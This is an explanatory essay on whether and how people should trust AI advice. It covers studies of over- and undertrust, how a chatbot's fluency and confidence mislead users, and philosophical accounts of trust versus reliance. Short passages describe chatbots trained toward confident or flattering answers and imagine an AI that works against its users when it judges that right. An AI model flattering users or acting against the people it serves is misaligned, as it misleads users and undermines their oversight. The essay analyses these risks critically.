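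A general distrust of experts is a worse reason to prefer a chatbot. Much of the medical information in LLMs comes from the writings of doctors and medical researchers, so someone who thinks the whole profession is mistaken has little reason to believe a chatbot that repeats its conclusions. Someone who merely finds doctors rushed or condescending may still reasonably prefer one. An unreliable doctor also doesn't make a chatbot more reliable, and if both are poor, it may be best to follow neither.

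### Whether AI advice is better

People undertrust AI relative to a human adviser only if the AI's advice is better, and the evidence on this is mixed. In finance, King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a comparison in which 190 professional advisers and nine LLMs assessed the same ten fictional wealthy clients and recommended one of seven portfolios for each.

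Most versions of the AI recommended safer portfolios than the professionals and took less account of differences between clients, which suggests that people have some reason to doubt that AI treats them as individuals. The extra caution barely reduced long-term volatility. With the most cautious version, an investment of £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 in 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. But a typical professional fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to about £190,300, and a fee above 1.03% would leave the client with less than even the most cautious AI would.

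The professionals were biased too, as they tended to project their own investment preferences onto their clients. The models varied a great deal. Some newer ones recommended more risk than the humans did, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of human recommendations. So it makes little sense to ask whether people trust AI too little with their savings without specifying which AI and what human advice would cost them.

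For many people, the realistic alternative to an AI adviser is no adviser at all. Choukhmane and colleagues found that following LLMs' recommendations would give almost everyone over 30 a sizeable savings buffer. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a test in which seven chatbots gave sound advice overall, though with some demographic bias and inconsistency. Someone who would otherwise save nothing could gain a lot from such advice, even if a good human adviser would be better.

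There is no agreed way to score advice on ethical dilemmas. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that most people would not choose to take ethical advice from a computer, but feel more positively about it once they see how good it can be. This matches Merkle's finding that people like AI advice more than they expect to. It is evidence that people underestimate how helpful they will find the advice, but not necessarily how good it is.

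In health, formulas have a long record of outperforming clinicians, which supports the premise for predictions made from a fixed set of facts. Landrum's experiment does not show that the premise holds for chatbots, because the researchers supplied the same accurate advice under every label. Whether a patient should prefer a chatbot to a doctor also depends on how well each finds out what is wrong, which Meehl's comparison left out.

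### Undertrust on average and overtrust in particular cases

If people used AI advice well, a person with an AI should do at least as well as the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, found that people working with an AI did significantly worse than that on average. Ignoring good advice or accepting bad advice could cause this, and the same person may do both.

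Suppose someone disagrees with an AI on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 81 of the 90 routine questions and 2 of the 10 unusual ones. The person cannot tell the two kinds apart and follows the AI half the time, at random.

| | Follows the AI half the time | Always follows the AI | Follows the AI only on routine questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on 90 routine questions | 45 | 81 | 81 |
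| Right answers on 10 unusual questions | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 83 | 89 |

Compared with someone who can tell routine questions from unusual ones, this person loses 36 right answers by trusting the AI too little on routine questions and three by trusting it too much on unusual ones. Undertrust is the more common mistake, but overtrust does more harm overall if an error on an unusual question is more than 12 times as harmful as an error on a routine one. That could easily be so if the routine questions are about minor ailments and the unusual ones are about rare emergencies.

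Seeing a machine's errors also affects whether people trust it too little or too much. The participants who lost confidence in Dietvorst's model had seen its practice forecasts beside the true results, and Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. Chatbot users often never learn that an answer was wrong, so they may keep expectations as high as those of Dietvorst's participants who had seen no forecasts. In the fund-choice experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, but lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one.

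Advising everyone to trust AI more would therefore have mixed effects. In the example, a person who began to follow the AI every time would get 36 more of the routine questions right, but only two of the unusual ones instead of five.

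## The view that AI defeats the cues by which people judge one another

People need some sign of when an AI is wrong if they are to follow it only when it is right. Human advisers give such signs, including hesitation, vagueness and an obvious wish to make a sale. Some researchers argue that these signs fail with chatbots, because a chatbot's wrong answers look much like its right ones.

Proponents of this view agree with the continuity view that people respond to the same signs in machines as in one another, but they think the signs are weaker evidence of trustworthiness when they come from a machine. If so, someone who treats a chatbot exactly as they treat a colleague could trust the colleague to the right degree but misjudge how far to trust the chatbot.

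### Epistemic vigilance

The argument starts from a theory proposed by Sperber, Clément and colleagues in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), that humans have a set of mental processes for checking what others tell them. Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, later based his case against gullibility on the same idea. The paper compares vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but keep half an eye on everyone and pay more attention if someone behaves oddly. People can therefore be vigilant and still trust others, though not blindly.

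Some of these checks concern the speaker, who must be both competent enough to have accurate information and benevolent enough to intend to share it. Both depend on the subject and the circumstances. In one of Sperber and colleagues' examples, you can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less when she is selling one. A speaker's track record also matters, and even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. But judging each speaker on each subject takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression.

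People also check the message itself. To understand a statement, they call related beliefs to mind and may notice that it conflicts with one of them. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes many years, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil. People also notice how a speaker delivers a message, including any hesitation, hedging or misplaced confidence.

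### Signals that cost a machine almost nothing

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that LLMs may get past these checks without deceiving anyone. His argument has five steps:

1. Vigilance is a search for reasons to doubt. When people find none, they provisionally accept what they hear.
2. Some human qualities are reassuring because they are costly. It usually takes knowledge to speak fluently about a complicated subject, and it takes time and effort to attend closely to someone else's problem.
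3. LLMs really do have versions of these qualities. Their text is fluent and addresses the user's own question, and they have no commission to earn.
4. These qualities cost an LLM almost nothing, so they accompany its bad answers as well as its good ones.
5. Users therefore find no reason to doubt, and accept answers that they should have questioned.

Maynard calls such qualities "honest non-signals" because the LLM really has them, but they do not carry the information they would carry in a person. For example, apparent disinterest is reassuring in a person because someone with nothing to gain has little reason to mislead you. An LLM may have no interests of its own, but that gives it no reason to get things right either, and Maynard notes that the organisation behind it may have interests.

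A liar's signals, by contrast, are false. William Thompson, the original confidence man, pretended to be an acquaintance, and a victim who asked for his name might have exposed him. An LLM's fluency involves no pretence for a suspicious user to uncover, and the mistake lies in what the user infers from it.

Advertising is a closer comparison, since an advertiser can easily call a product the best. But people know this, and they know that the advertiser wants their money and that everyone gets the same advertisement. Maynard thinks chatbots lack these warning signs. Their answers look as if they took effort, aren't obviously meant to sell anything, and respond to the individual user.

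*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about writing. Polished prose used to require education and editing, so it helped readers identify competent writers. Now that anyone can generate it, expert testimony and fabrication can look equally polished.

Readers may also lose ways to trace and compare sources. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that search engines left users to judge a range of documents, whereas a chatbot merges them into one answer that seems authoritative. Kubsch (2026) points out in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that people can trace a human claim back to whoever first made it. Chatbots can supply references, but an invented reference looks the same as a real one.

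### The value of fluent speech

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much difference this could make. For a cue such as fluency, the rule is:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × (probability of the cue from someone who knows / probability of the cue from someone who does not)

Suppose a stranger has a 50% chance of knowing the answer to your question, and that people speak fluently 80% of the time when they know the answer and 20% of the time when they don't. If the stranger speaks fluently, the probability that they know the answer rises to 80%. If they don't, it falls to 20%. Fluency therefore helps you tell good advisers from bad ones.

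Now suppose a chatbot is right on half of such questions and is equally fluent when right and wrong. The two probabilities are the same, so the odds stay at 1 to 1, and the user should still be 50% sure. A user who treats the chatbot's fluency like a person's will be 80% sure.

The size of this error depends on how often the chatbot is right:

| How often the chatbot is right | How sure a user should be of a fluent answer | How sure a user will be after treating its fluency like a person's |
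|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% |

These figures assume that the user knows how often the chatbot is right. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 70% of the time, when it is right 90% of the time, will end up about 90% sure of its fluent answers. They underestimate the chatbot's accuracy but read too much into its fluency, and the two mistakes cancel out, so their trust is correct on average.

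Uninformative cues therefore do not necessarily make people trust chatbots too much overall, but they remove one way of telling which answers are wrong. The user in the example will be as sure of the 10% of answers that are wrong as of the 90% that are right. The example assumes that fluency is unrelated to accuracy. If a chatbot's wrong answers were slightly vaguer than its right ones, an attentive user could still learn something from its style.

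### Conversational style and expressed confidence

Experiments confirm that a chatbot's manner affects what people believe. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, received false information in reply and rated its credibility. The researchers randomly varied how conversational the assistant was. They also gave each participant one of four levels of help with checking the answer: none, a small warning icon, a button they could click to check it, or a button they had to click before continuing.

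Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar explain the effect with what they call the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style made this belief less likely to come to mind.

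The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer, which nearly half did when checking was optional. Those who chose to check may already have been more sceptical, so their lower trust may not be entirely due to the tool. All participants received false information, so the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or makes them believe everything more.

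A friendly tone has a similar effect. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. A chatbot suggested correct answers to three and wrong answers to the other three. Some participants saw its answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis and the opening words "Amazing question!" They agreed with the wrong answers more often than participants who saw the neutral version.

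Participants could also check answers by searching the web or asking another AI. Some always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer. This would be expected if the answers gave few clues about which ones needed checking.

Expressed confidence may also lose its value as a cue. Developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports evidence that this biases LLMs towards confident wording, probably because raters find it more helpful. It also argues that people use words like "probably" fairly consistently, while LLMs likely do not. If so, a chatbot's expressions of doubt may also be hard to interpret.

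There is less evidence about how this wording affects users. Kim and colleagues (2024) studied an AI that expressed uncertainty in its answers to medical questions, and let participants consult other sources too. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, people with access to the AI checked less for themselves and were less accurate overall than people without it, despite its uncertain wording.

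None of these studies measures how well a real chatbot's manner indicates whether its answers are right. Liao and Sundar, and Yazan and colleagues, decided in advance which answers would be false and varied the style separately, so style gave no information about accuracy. Their experiments support the claim that people respond to a chatbot's manner. To show that manner is a poor guide outside the laboratory, researchers would also have to compare the fluency and confidence of a chatbot's ordinary answers with how often those answers are right.

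### Objections

Maynard presents his argument as a hypothesis and says nobody has yet tested it directly. He expects the effect to be weaker when people have been warned, face an important decision, have repeatedly seen the AI fail, know the subject well or are comparing several sources. These exceptions cover many situations where overtrust would do the most harm. The hypothesis applies best to casual questions on unfamiliar subjects, where a chatbot is the only source.

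People can also judge an answer by what they already know, however fluent it is. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave each of 99 Polish students one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health, all written by an LLM in the same style. Students rated the accurate dialogue's credibility at 5.30 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.73 for a dialogue with moderately pseudoscientific claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and 3.36 for one that claimed muscles' electromagnetic fields realign neural pathways.

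The students clearly noticed that something was wrong with the false dialogues but did not firmly reject them, since both averages were close to the middle of the scale. The difference between those averages could have been due to chance, even though one dialogue was much more absurd than the other.

Zhang and colleagues found much less discernment. Without extra help, their 81 participants gave fabricated AI-generated summaries an average rating of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One possible reason for the contrast is that students know something about exercise, whereas most people cannot spot a fabrication on a subject new to them.

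People may miss an error that sounds technical even when they know enough to catch it. Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The AI answers that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so the ball loses some energy. The terminology is correct but the explanation is wrong, because gravity returns that energy on the way down. The ball actually loses energy as heat and sound when it hits the floor. A student may know enough physics to work this out and still not try, because the answer sounds expert.

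Another objection is that human con artists also fake costly signals. Madoff had the manner and reputation of a successful investor, and Sperber and colleagues accept that people can project a false image of trustworthiness. In the Bayesian example, suppose that con artists raise the probability of fluent speech from people who do not know the answer from 0.2 to 0.3. The probability that a fluent stranger knows the answer would then fall from 80% to about 73%. Fluency therefore keeps most of its value as a cue as long as con artists are fairly rare, but it has no value as a cue when a chatbot is equally fluent when right and wrong.

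Kubsch makes a related point in reply to Mercier. He accepts that people are hard to fool in human conversation, but thinks this is because human speakers have reputations to lose, have interests that listeners can weigh, and face consequences over time for unjustified confidence. An LLM can sound just as confident without these constraints. On this account, people's vigilance works as well as ever, but the cues it depends on no longer help them judge reliability when the speaker is an LLM.

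### Whether people will adapt

If people have learned which cues to trust, they may be able to relearn. They became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and Maynard accepts that they may become sceptical of AI too. Research on why familiar statements seem truer than new ones offers some support. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people treat statements that are easy to process as true because such statements have usually been true in their experience. He found that people could learn the opposite when easy statements were usually false. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, concluded that the feeling of ease is automatic but people's interpretation of it is not.

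Learning about chatbots may be harder, partly because such lessons can fail to carry over from one cue to another. In later experiments, people who learned to distrust statements in easily readable colours did not extend this distrust to statements that were easy to process because they had seen them before.

Chatbot users also learn a less useful lesson than participants in Unkelbach's experiment, who could treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement was false. If a chatbot is always fluent and usually right, its users correctly learn that fluent answers are usually right, but this does not help them find the wrong ones.

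In Yazan and colleagues' study, regular chatbot users trusted chatbots more and knew more about them. Those who knew more were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, which gives some reason to doubt Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users may be especially vulnerable. But people who already trusted chatbots may have chosen to use them more, so surveys of experienced users cannot show whether using chatbots has led people to adapt.

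A better test would follow new users for about a year and give a randomly chosen half of them regular feedback on which answers were wrong. The researchers would occasionally show everyone equally fluent right and wrong answers on new subjects. If the mismatch is temporary, people should come to believe the wrong answers less but still believe the right ones. If they come to doubt both equally, they have become more suspicious but no better at telling them apart. Labels seem to have this second effect. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI label made even true news headlines seem less accurate.

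Researchers would also need to find out whether chatbots' answers contain any cues worth learning. If nothing in an answer's style predicts errors, experience alone cannot make style useful again, and people will have to check the content or use outside evidence. Such evidence can help a great deal when it is reliable. When Zhang and colleagues added a display showing how much evidence supported each summary, participants rated true summaries 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones. But the researchers had set the display to be correct every time, and their automatic version was barely better than chance at detecting false answers in a test of 200.

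Developers could also end the mismatch by training chatbots to express doubt mainly when they are likely to be wrong. Hesitation would then mean roughly what it means in a person, and users could rely on it again. They would still need to know about the change, and a cue that worked with one model might fail with the next.

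## The view that a machine can be relied on but not trusted

If a chatbot sounded unsure only when it was likely to be wrong, people would have a much better idea of when to rely on it. Many philosophers would still deny that anyone could trust it. They reserve the word "trust" for an attitude towards someone with motives or obligations, whereas psychologists also apply it to autopilots and other equipment. In the philosophers' sense, a person who trusts a machine has mistaken it for something with motives or obligations, however good its advice is.

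You rely on a shelf when you put a vase on it, but if the shelf collapses, it would be odd to feel more than disappointed in it. You also rely on a friend who promises to keep your vase indoors while you are on holiday. If the friend puts it in the garden and it breaks, you could reasonably feel betrayed. Philosophers usually explain the difference by saying that trust is reliance plus something extra, but they disagree about what the extra element is.

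### Goodwill, responsibility and commitment

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that trusting people means relying on their goodwill, and not just on their habits or fears. Immanuel Kant's hours were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his routine and not on any concern for them. Trusting someone leaves you open to harm because their goodwill has limits. Baier therefore initially defined trust as accepting that someone could treat you with ill will, or without goodwill, while not expecting them to. For example, if you trust a friend to look after your vase, you give them the chance to neglect it but are confident that they will not.

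Richard Holton objected in 1994 to defining trust as reliance on goodwill, because a confidence trickster also relies on people's goodwill, as Ferrario (2026) recounts in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. William Thompson, for example, needed strangers to be kind enough to lend him their watches, but we would hardly say he trusted them. Holton proposed that trust is reliance from a "participant stance", which you take towards a friend but not a shelf. Taking this stance means treating someone as responsible for what they do, which includes being ready to feel betrayed if they fail you and grateful if they don't.

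*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* questions Baier and Holton's shared assumption that trust involves reliance. People rely on things for practical reasons, and might put a vase on a rickety shelf because there is nowhere else to put it. Trust does not seem to work that way. Having nobody else to leave the vase with is a reason to leave it with your friend, but it does not make you trust them.

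Karen Jones (1996) described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, and an expectation that the thought of your counting on them will move them to act. She warned that because this optimism affects how people interpret evidence, trust leads to "selective interpretation, which means that one can be fooled" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, if your vase goes missing, you will probably assume that a friend you trust has moved it somewhere safer before you suspect that they have sold it.

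Katherine Hawley (2014) thought that you trust people when you believe they have a commitment to do something and you rely on them to meet it, whether or not they feel goodwill toward you. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and lets you eat the leftovers. If the colleague brings less one day, you go hungry, but you have no grounds to feel betrayed. You might if the two of you had planned to share the meal.

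Hawley's account also explains distrust, which is more than not relying on someone. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* notes that you don't rely on your friends to buy you champagne five days a week, but you don't distrust them either. To distrust people in Hawley's sense, you must believe they have a commitment and be unwilling to rely on them to meet it.

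### Ryan's argument

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses these accounts to argue that nobody can trust AI. The paper was a response to a group of experts, set up by the European Commission, who had said that trustworthiness should extend to AI itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trust is more than a prediction that someone will do something. The person you trust must be able to betray you, and not merely disappoint you.
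2. To be capable of betrayal, they must act either out of goodwill towards you or out of a commitment for which others can hold them responsible.
3. AI feels nothing, so it has no goodwill and your reliance on it cannot move it.
4. AI is not morally responsible for what it does.
5. Therefore people can rely on AI but cannot trust it.

Ryan supports the first premise with a borrowed example of a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal penalties. His female staff can predict that he will treat them well, and they may be right to rely on him. But if they know his motive, they do not trust him, and he can disappoint them without betraying them.

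According to arguments like Ryan's, it makes no sense to ask whether AI deserves trust, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is. This is a stronger claim than that AI is untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that a malicious person is untrustworthy, but it still makes sense to ask whether they deserve trust. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the Commission's expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

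The third premise is the easiest to question. Jones thought that people could trust firms and government bodies, which have no feelings of their own, and wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Ryan's requirement that the trusted party consciously feel something therefore goes further than her account. Ryan could reply that trusting a firm means trusting the people in it, who do have feelings, but that would not explain why Jones left room for artificial agents.

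Ryan's paper is also about narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and describes any emotion they display as a response programmed in advance. This description fits LLMs poorly, because developers train them and do not write their replies. One of Ryan's reasons for denying that AI feels emotion therefore does not apply to LLMs, although this does not show that they feel anything.

The fourth premise is more secure. An LLM can produce an apology, but it cannot compensate anyone and has no reputation that it fears losing. Still, the premise might not hold for every future system. Zanotti and colleagues assume that current systems have no motives or moral obligations, but they leave open whether an AI could one day have consciousness and free will.

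### Al's argument from what trust does

Pepijn Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, reaches the same conclusion by asking what trust is for. People depend on one another, which makes them vulnerable. Trust reduces this vulnerability by signalling "I'm counting on you", which a trustworthy person treats as an extra reason to act. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car partly because they hope their trust will make the teenager more responsible. Al argues that trust has no such effect on AI, just as it cannot make a shelf stronger. YouTube's algorithm, for example, will not recommend better videos to people who trust it.

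This test does not limit trust to human beings. Al thinks that people can trust dogs and hospitals, since dogs and hospital staff can respond to trust. A hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy even if its care were perfect. Ryan thinks dogs cannot be trusted, and says that a dog that tears up a sofa can only disappoint its owner.

Chatbots are a harder case for Al than YouTube or Google Maps, because they respond to what people write. If a user adds "I'm counting on you, because I have to take this medicine tonight", an LLM may well give a more careful answer. Al could reply that the sentence works like any other change of wording, and that an instruction to be thorough might have had the same effect. But Al's argument depends on what trust does. If telling a chatbot that you depend on it for something consistently made it take more care over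 that thing, the signal would work, whether or not the chatbot felt anything. That finding would seriously weaken Al's argument, but not Ryan's.

Researchers could test this by giving an LLM the same questions with a sentence expressing trust, a plain request for accuracy, or neither, and counting the errors in each set of answers. If the sentence about trust reduced errors no more than the request for accuracy did, Al's comparison with a shelf would look fairer.

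### What kind of mistake this makes overtrust

Someone who puts a piano on a shelf made for books relies on the shelf too much because they misjudge how much it can bear. If Ryan is right, trusting AI is instead a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. Better calibration would not correct this mistake, because someone who trusts a chatbot that has never been wrong still makes it.

Many of the best-known cases of overtrust in AI do not involve the mistake of crediting a machine with goodwill. Michael Cohen wrongly assumed that Google Bard would list only real cases, but he did not imagine that it wished him well. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had no need to believe this of their automated aid either. Ryan's view therefore cannot fully explain why people follow bad advice from machines.

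The view is more useful for explaining some of the harm that follows when people do see a machine as a friend. If you ask a friend how to word an advertisement for your house, they might also warn you that you are about to miss a tax deadline, because they care about you. A chatbot may volunteer such a warning too, but a user who believes it is looking out for them may take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

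Jones's point about selective interpretation suggests another harm. If a friend gives you bad advice, you may excuse it because they meant well. This can be reasonable, since someone who means well will probably try harder next time. A user who excuses a chatbot in the same way has no such reason to expect better advice.

Ryan's main concern is that people who say an AI broke their trust may overlook the responsibility of those who built it or chose to use it. Some philosophers argue that it is unfair to blame developers for systems that learn and act unpredictably. Ryan finds this absurd, and compares it to a car manufacturer denying responsibility for a crash because the car was driving itself. Ryan says that people who use eBay rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company. The same distinction applies to the Horizon scandal, where the Post Office and the people who worked with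 it could betray the sub-postmasters, but the software that failed them could not.

The concern that talk of trusting AI distracts people from its makers is reasonable, but it does not depend on the meaning of "trust". A person can say "I trusted the brakes" and still sue the garage. Experiments would be needed to show whether such talk has this effect, and neither Ryan nor Al presents any evidence on it.

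### Accounts on which people can trust objects

Other philosophers think the orthodox accounts are too narrow. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff 2023) describes several alternatives, the most radical of which is C. Thi Nguyen's. Nguyen holds that to trust something is to rely on it with an "unquestioning attitude". You immediately accept that it will do what you need, and you tend to dismiss questions about whether it will. You can have this attitude towards a rope or the ground as well as towards a person.

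The two approaches classify many cases differently:

| Case | If trust requires goodwill or commitment | If trust is an unquestioning attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's neighbours set their clocks by him and never wonder whether he will appear | Reliance | Trust |
| You count on your friend's goodwill but ask for a photograph of the vase every day | Trust, on some accounts | Reliance |
| You put a vase on a shelf whose strength you have not considered for years | Reliance | Trust |
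| A user acts on a chatbot's answers and never wonders whether they are right | Reliance | Trust |
| A user checks every answer before acting on it | Reliance | Reliance |

Philosophers in the orthodox tradition disagree about the daily photographs, because some of them, including Baier, think that too much checking destroys trust.

Nguyen's account suits the study of overtrust in machines because it describes what people do wrong when they stop asking questions, without assuming that they believe anything strange about the machine. But people can fail to check without having an unquestioning attitude. Skitka's students may have been too busy to look at the gauges, and might have welcomed a reminder. Nguyen's account also does less to explain the example of the vases. If you had stopped asking questions about both the shelf and your friend, then on his account you trusted both, so something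 else must explain why only your friend could betray you.

Functional accounts take a middle position. Philip Nickel holds that people trust a system when they give it discretion over something valuable, predict that it will serve its purpose, and think that it ought to. A shelf ought to hold a vase, so if it collapses, it has fallen short of a standard, and you can blame the designer. Viehoff notes that Nickel places the blame on the designer, so Nickel's account allows people to trust a diagnostic system without excusing its makers.

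*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) describes a related account by Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that artefacts have functions, and that an artefact is in a sense obliged to follow the norms that come with its functions. Some functions come from the designer's plan, while others come from the history that explains why the artefact is there. These could conflict in a chatbot. If a company designs a chatbot to inform people but trains it by rewarding answers that people like, the chatbot may have one function that requires accuracy and another that favours flattery. Anyone who bases trustworthiness on function would then have to specify which function counts.

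Pluralists think the word "trust" covers more than one attitude. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, in which you rely on someone and expect them to come through, from affective trust, in which you also think they ought to come through because you depend on them. Only affective trust can be betrayed. Zanotti and colleagues similarly propose treating trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a shared core. Both sides could then be partly right, but Viehoff points out that most participants in the debate want to explain a single difference between trust and reliance, and they give contradictory answers about cases such as Kant's neighbours.

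Ferrario finds it "somewhat disheartening" that philosophers were still arguing at the end of 2025 about whether machines can be trusted or only relied on, and expects that they will never all agree. Every account of trust between people faces counterexamples, so none is an obvious standard for judging machines. Experiments have not settled the question either, as reviews have found the evidence inconsistent and the methods often weak.

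Ferrario therefore starts from reliance and treats trust as a property of it that comes in degrees. For example, a lung specialist called Bob uses an AI to read X-rays. He follows the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, as do his colleagues. But before each decision, Bob rereads the system's documentation, compares it with the latest research and interrupts other doctors to ask their opinions. His colleagues reach equally good decisions with much less effort. In Ferrario's terms, everyone relies on the AI appropriately, but Bob trusts it less. Trust increases as people put less effort into monitoring the AI and as they become more confident that they will benefit from its help.

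This approach has the advantage that researchers can measure trust in human and machine advisers in the same way, by recording how much people check. It also explains why trust can be valuable, since Bob's extra checks take time and don't make him more accurate. It is not meant to explain betrayal, and someone who thinks trust is important because it can be betrayed will feel that Ferrario is describing something other than trust.

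### Feeling betrayed by a chatbot

People sometimes say that a machine has betrayed them. This does not refute the orthodox view, which is about when it is fitting to feel betrayed, not when people actually do. People make the same mistake about each other. The colleague who eats someone else's leftovers might feel betrayed when there are none, and Hawley would say that the feeling was unjustified.

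But if defenders of the orthodox view can dismiss every feeling of betrayal by a machine as a mistake, it is hard to see what could count against the view. Viehoff observes that people readily say they trust Google Maps, but Zanotti and colleagues point out that people use "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably, which makes intuitions about AI hard to test. It would be more informative to study people who understand that a chatbot is a program and do not think it cares about them. If they still felt betrayed by it, and not just disappointed, the feeling would not depend on a belief in the chatbot's goodwill. Defenders would then have to explain why well-informed people kept making the mistake.

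Some users who feel betrayed by a chatbot may also have been betrayed by the company behind it. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as a loyal companion, then changes its personality overnight to save money. A user may complain that the chatbot has turned on them. The company invited people to depend on the chatbot and then let them down, so telling the user that software cannot betray anyone would overlook a real wrong.

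### Promises and expressions of care

LLMs can write "I promise" and "I care about you". For Baier and Jones, such words matter only as evidence of goodwill. They are imperfect evidence even from people, since a swindler can say them too. They are even weaker evidence from an LLM, because its training on human writing would lead it to produce them whether or not it had anything like goodwill.

A promise can bind someone who does not mean it. If your friend promised to keep the vase indoors without intending to, they were still committed to doing so, and you could hold them to it. So if Hawley is right that trust depends on commitment, an LLM's lack of feelings does not settle whether people can trust it.

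It is also not enough that many chatbots cannot do what they promise. A chatbot that says it will remind you about an appointment may have no means of contacting you, but an AI agent with access to your calendar could send the reminder. Even then, the agent itself does not seem able to answer for the promise. Your friend would owe you an explanation and perhaps a new vase, but if the agent fails, you can reasonably demand these only from the company that runs it. The most natural conclusion is that an AI's promise can sometimes create a commitment, but that the commitment belongs to the company, much as a shop assistant's promise can bind the shop.

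*Honesty and Its Limits* argues that honesty is tied to trust and not to reliance alone, so only something people can appropriately trust can be honest or dishonest. It contrasts two approaches to AI safety. Askell and colleagues' proposal for Claude, Anthropic's LLM, treats the system as something people can appropriately trust rather than as a mere tool, so it can be honest or dishonest. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. On the orthodox view of trust, it could be neither honest nor dishonest, however accurate it was. If Simion and Kelp are right about artefacts, both systems could be honest or dishonest.

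### Whether to build machines that people could trust

One argument is that engineers should not build an AI that meets all of Baier's conditions, even if they could, because anything that can honour your trust can also betray it. Ryan adds that someone worthy of trust must be free to break it for a good reason. If a friend asks you to keep a secret and then tells you that he has kidnapped a politician, you should call the police. An AI with the same freedom might disclose your secrets or work against you when it judged this to be right, and it might judge badly. A machine that is merely reliable can fail, as a shelf can collapse, but it cannot turn against you. So it would be safer to build only machines of this kind and to keep trust for people and institutions that must answer for what they do.

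A machine with no goodwill can do just as much harm as one that betrays you. Goodwill is also useful because no instructions cover every situation. People trust a babysitter partly because someone who cares about the child will cope sensibly with the unexpected. Baier noted that goodwill is not sufficient, since a well-meaning babysitter who paints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him. An AI that manages someone's affairs would need to care about the right things and stay within the limits of its job.

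The argument also links the danger to the wrong property. An AI that pursues goals in conflict with its users' goals can work against them whether or not it is capable of goodwill. An AI with its own goals but no goodwill would carry much of the risk of a false friend without the benefits of a real one. The argument therefore better supports building AI without its own goals, as Bengio proposes, than withholding goodwill from an AI that already has goals of its own.

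### What turns on the answer

For someone deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice, the definition of trust matters less than how often the chatbot is right. The definition matters more when companies and governments talk about AI. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (2025), think it makes sense to extend the idea of trust to AI by analogy, provided that the trust covers the whole network of people who build a system and supply its information. They also cite the view that European officials emphasise trustworthiness partly to persuade people to use AI. Such language could lead people to misunderstand what AI is, as Ryan's view implies, or to stop asking questions, as Nguyen's does, and either would be bad if the AI's advice was poor.

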